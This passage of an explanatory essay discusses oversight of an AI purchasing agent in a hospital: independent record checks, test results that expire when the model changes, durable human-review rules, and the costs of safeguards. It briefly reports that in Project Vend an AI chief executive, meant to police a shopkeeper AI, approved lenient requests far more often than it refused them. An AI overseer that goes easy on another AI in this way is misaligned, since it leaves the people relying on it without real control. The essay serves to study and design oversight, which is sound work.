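The finance department checks the result of each purchase by comparing the order, delivery and invoice, whether a person or the agent placed the order. This catches a supplier who charges for 500 boxes and delivers 400. The comparison takes little time per order, and software can do most of it. But it cannot show that the hospital needed 500 boxes. Nobody can formally specify everything a hospital should buy, so purchasing has no equivalent of Lean.

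The comparison works only if the records being compared are independent. Gartner expects supply rooms where AI replaces manual stock counts. If the same system counts the stock and places the orders, a counting error will make a mistaken order look correct. The hospital could have a person count the stock on 20 randomly chosen shelves each week.

A second AI may not be independent either. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic said it had blind spots because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. Fixed procedures worked better, and one of the most effective changes was making the shopkeeper double-check prices and delivery times before it replied to a customer.

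### When the model changes

The hospital's test report says that the agent can't strike its own deals. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that some oversight techniques rest on properties of current models that may not persist. The hospital should therefore write the claim so that it runs out:

> On 1 March, this model failed 48 of 50 negotiation tests. This result expires on 1 September or when the model, its tools or its instructions change, whichever comes first. After it expires, the agent may not email suppliers until staff repeat the tests.

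The last sentence matters most, because the claim's expiry has no effect unless a permission expires with it. The claim needs an expiry date even if the model stays the same, because users may find better ways to use the model. Six months is a generous limit, because if abilities double every four months, a new model at the end of that period could be nearly three times as capable as the one the hospital tested.

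The hospital should also reconsider its approval of the whole arrangement whenever it replaces the model. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about changes of use. Oversight of a self-driving car may depend on the assumption that a passenger can take over in heavy rain, which fails if a company starts using the car to transport children. Replacing a model can also make an assumption false, even if nothing else appears to have changed.

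The hospital could run the new model alongside the old one for a month without letting it place orders. Suppose the old model passes 120 orders to staff and the new one passes only 20. Staff should review the 100 orders that people would no longer see. Perhaps 70 involved only awkward paperwork and don't need human review. The other 30 might include new suppliers, long commitments or scarce drugs, and the hospital can add those categories to its reserved list before it switches models. It should avoid changing the agent's tools at the same time. Anthropic upgraded the model, tools and instructions together in Project Vend, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

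Re-approval takes staff time and delays improvements, including security fixes. A short test could be enough for a minor update, and a new model could get the full month. The process fails if the vendor replaces the model without telling anyone, so the hospital's contract should lock the model version and require notice of changes. Re-approval can also become a formality, especially after several upgrades have gone well.

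### One rule, drafted twice

The wording of a rule can decide whether it survives a better agent. This version lapses:

A buyer checks any contract that the agent marks as uncertain. The hospital may end these checks once buyers correct fewer than one contract in 200.

This one does not:

> The head of procurement decides whether the hospital signs any contract that names a sole supplier or lasts more than a year, including renewals. She records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The hospital requires this because its board answers to patients for their supplies. The agent's accuracy is not a reason to waive the rule. Only the board may change it, at a public meeting.

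Under the lapsing rule, the agent sends the buyer nothing when it is confident, and a low error rate ends the checks. The durable rule depends on what is in the contract. It also includes the reason for it, so a future manager who wants to drop the rule has to argue that the board no longer owes patients an answer.

The durable version isn't always better. When the agent chooses between two brands of identical gloves, mistakes are the only reason to check, so the hospital should stop routine checks once mistakes are rare enough. It should state this plan from the start and keep checking random samples in case the errors return.

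Some rules requiring human review look durable but lapse as the AI improves. A hospital might promise to review as many orders as it takes to reach 99% accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison that used this kind of target. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one AI system's work and 29.6% of another's, although the systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The comparison helps buyers see that similar accuracy can hide a large difference in staffing costs. But a rule based on such a target requires no review once an agent reaches the target alone.

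### What if competitors skip the safeguards?

A hospital that pays for reviewers, drills and retesting has higher costs than one that doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues don't address the objection that cheaper competitors will win, which may be the biggest obstacle to their proposals. They do respond to three other objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem and that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. Part of their answer to the last is that nobody has yet demonstrated AI that good, but this would no longer hold if somebody did.

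Suppose the safeguards cost $200,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a $30 million disaster from 2% to 1%. They prevent $300,000 of expected damage a year, so they are worth having. But if half the damage would fall on patients and others who never receive compensation, the hospital saves only $150,000 a year and loses money on the safeguards. A rival without them has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years with no disaster, and will look better managed throughout.

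Liability can correct this by making the hospital pay for all the harm it causes. Manheim and Homewood list liability as a form of oversight that works after the event. They oppose undisclosed accidents and no-fault settlements because these stop other firms from learning. Liability works poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a purchasing decision, or when the damages exceed what the organisation owns.

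An insurer could offer lower premiums to hospitals that share their spending limits and their results from planted-error tests. This would turn a rare future loss into a yearly cost that managers notice. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and few of those involve AI agents that run a hospital's purchasing. Insurers may therefore overcharge every hospital or refuse to cover AI losses.

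Large customers can act sooner. Many American hospitals buy through shared purchasing organisations, which could refuse to buy any agent unless its vendor agrees to keep the model version fixed, give notice of changes and support external spending caps. Once a vendor has built these features for its biggest customers, it can offer them to small ones at little extra cost. But a hospital can't use such a contract to make a rival hospital keep its reviewers.

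Only law or regulation can impose that cost on every competitor. This is easiest with a utility that has a local monopoly, because the regulator that requires the safeguards can also let the company recover their cost through its prices. Hospitals mostly compete with others under the same national rules, so a legal minimum for staffing and drills would not put one at a disadvantage to its neighbours. A software company that sells worldwide is more likely to be at a disadvantage, because rivals elsewhere may not face the same law. Lawmakers could reduce that disadvantage by applying the rule to every agent used in the country, wherever its developer is based.
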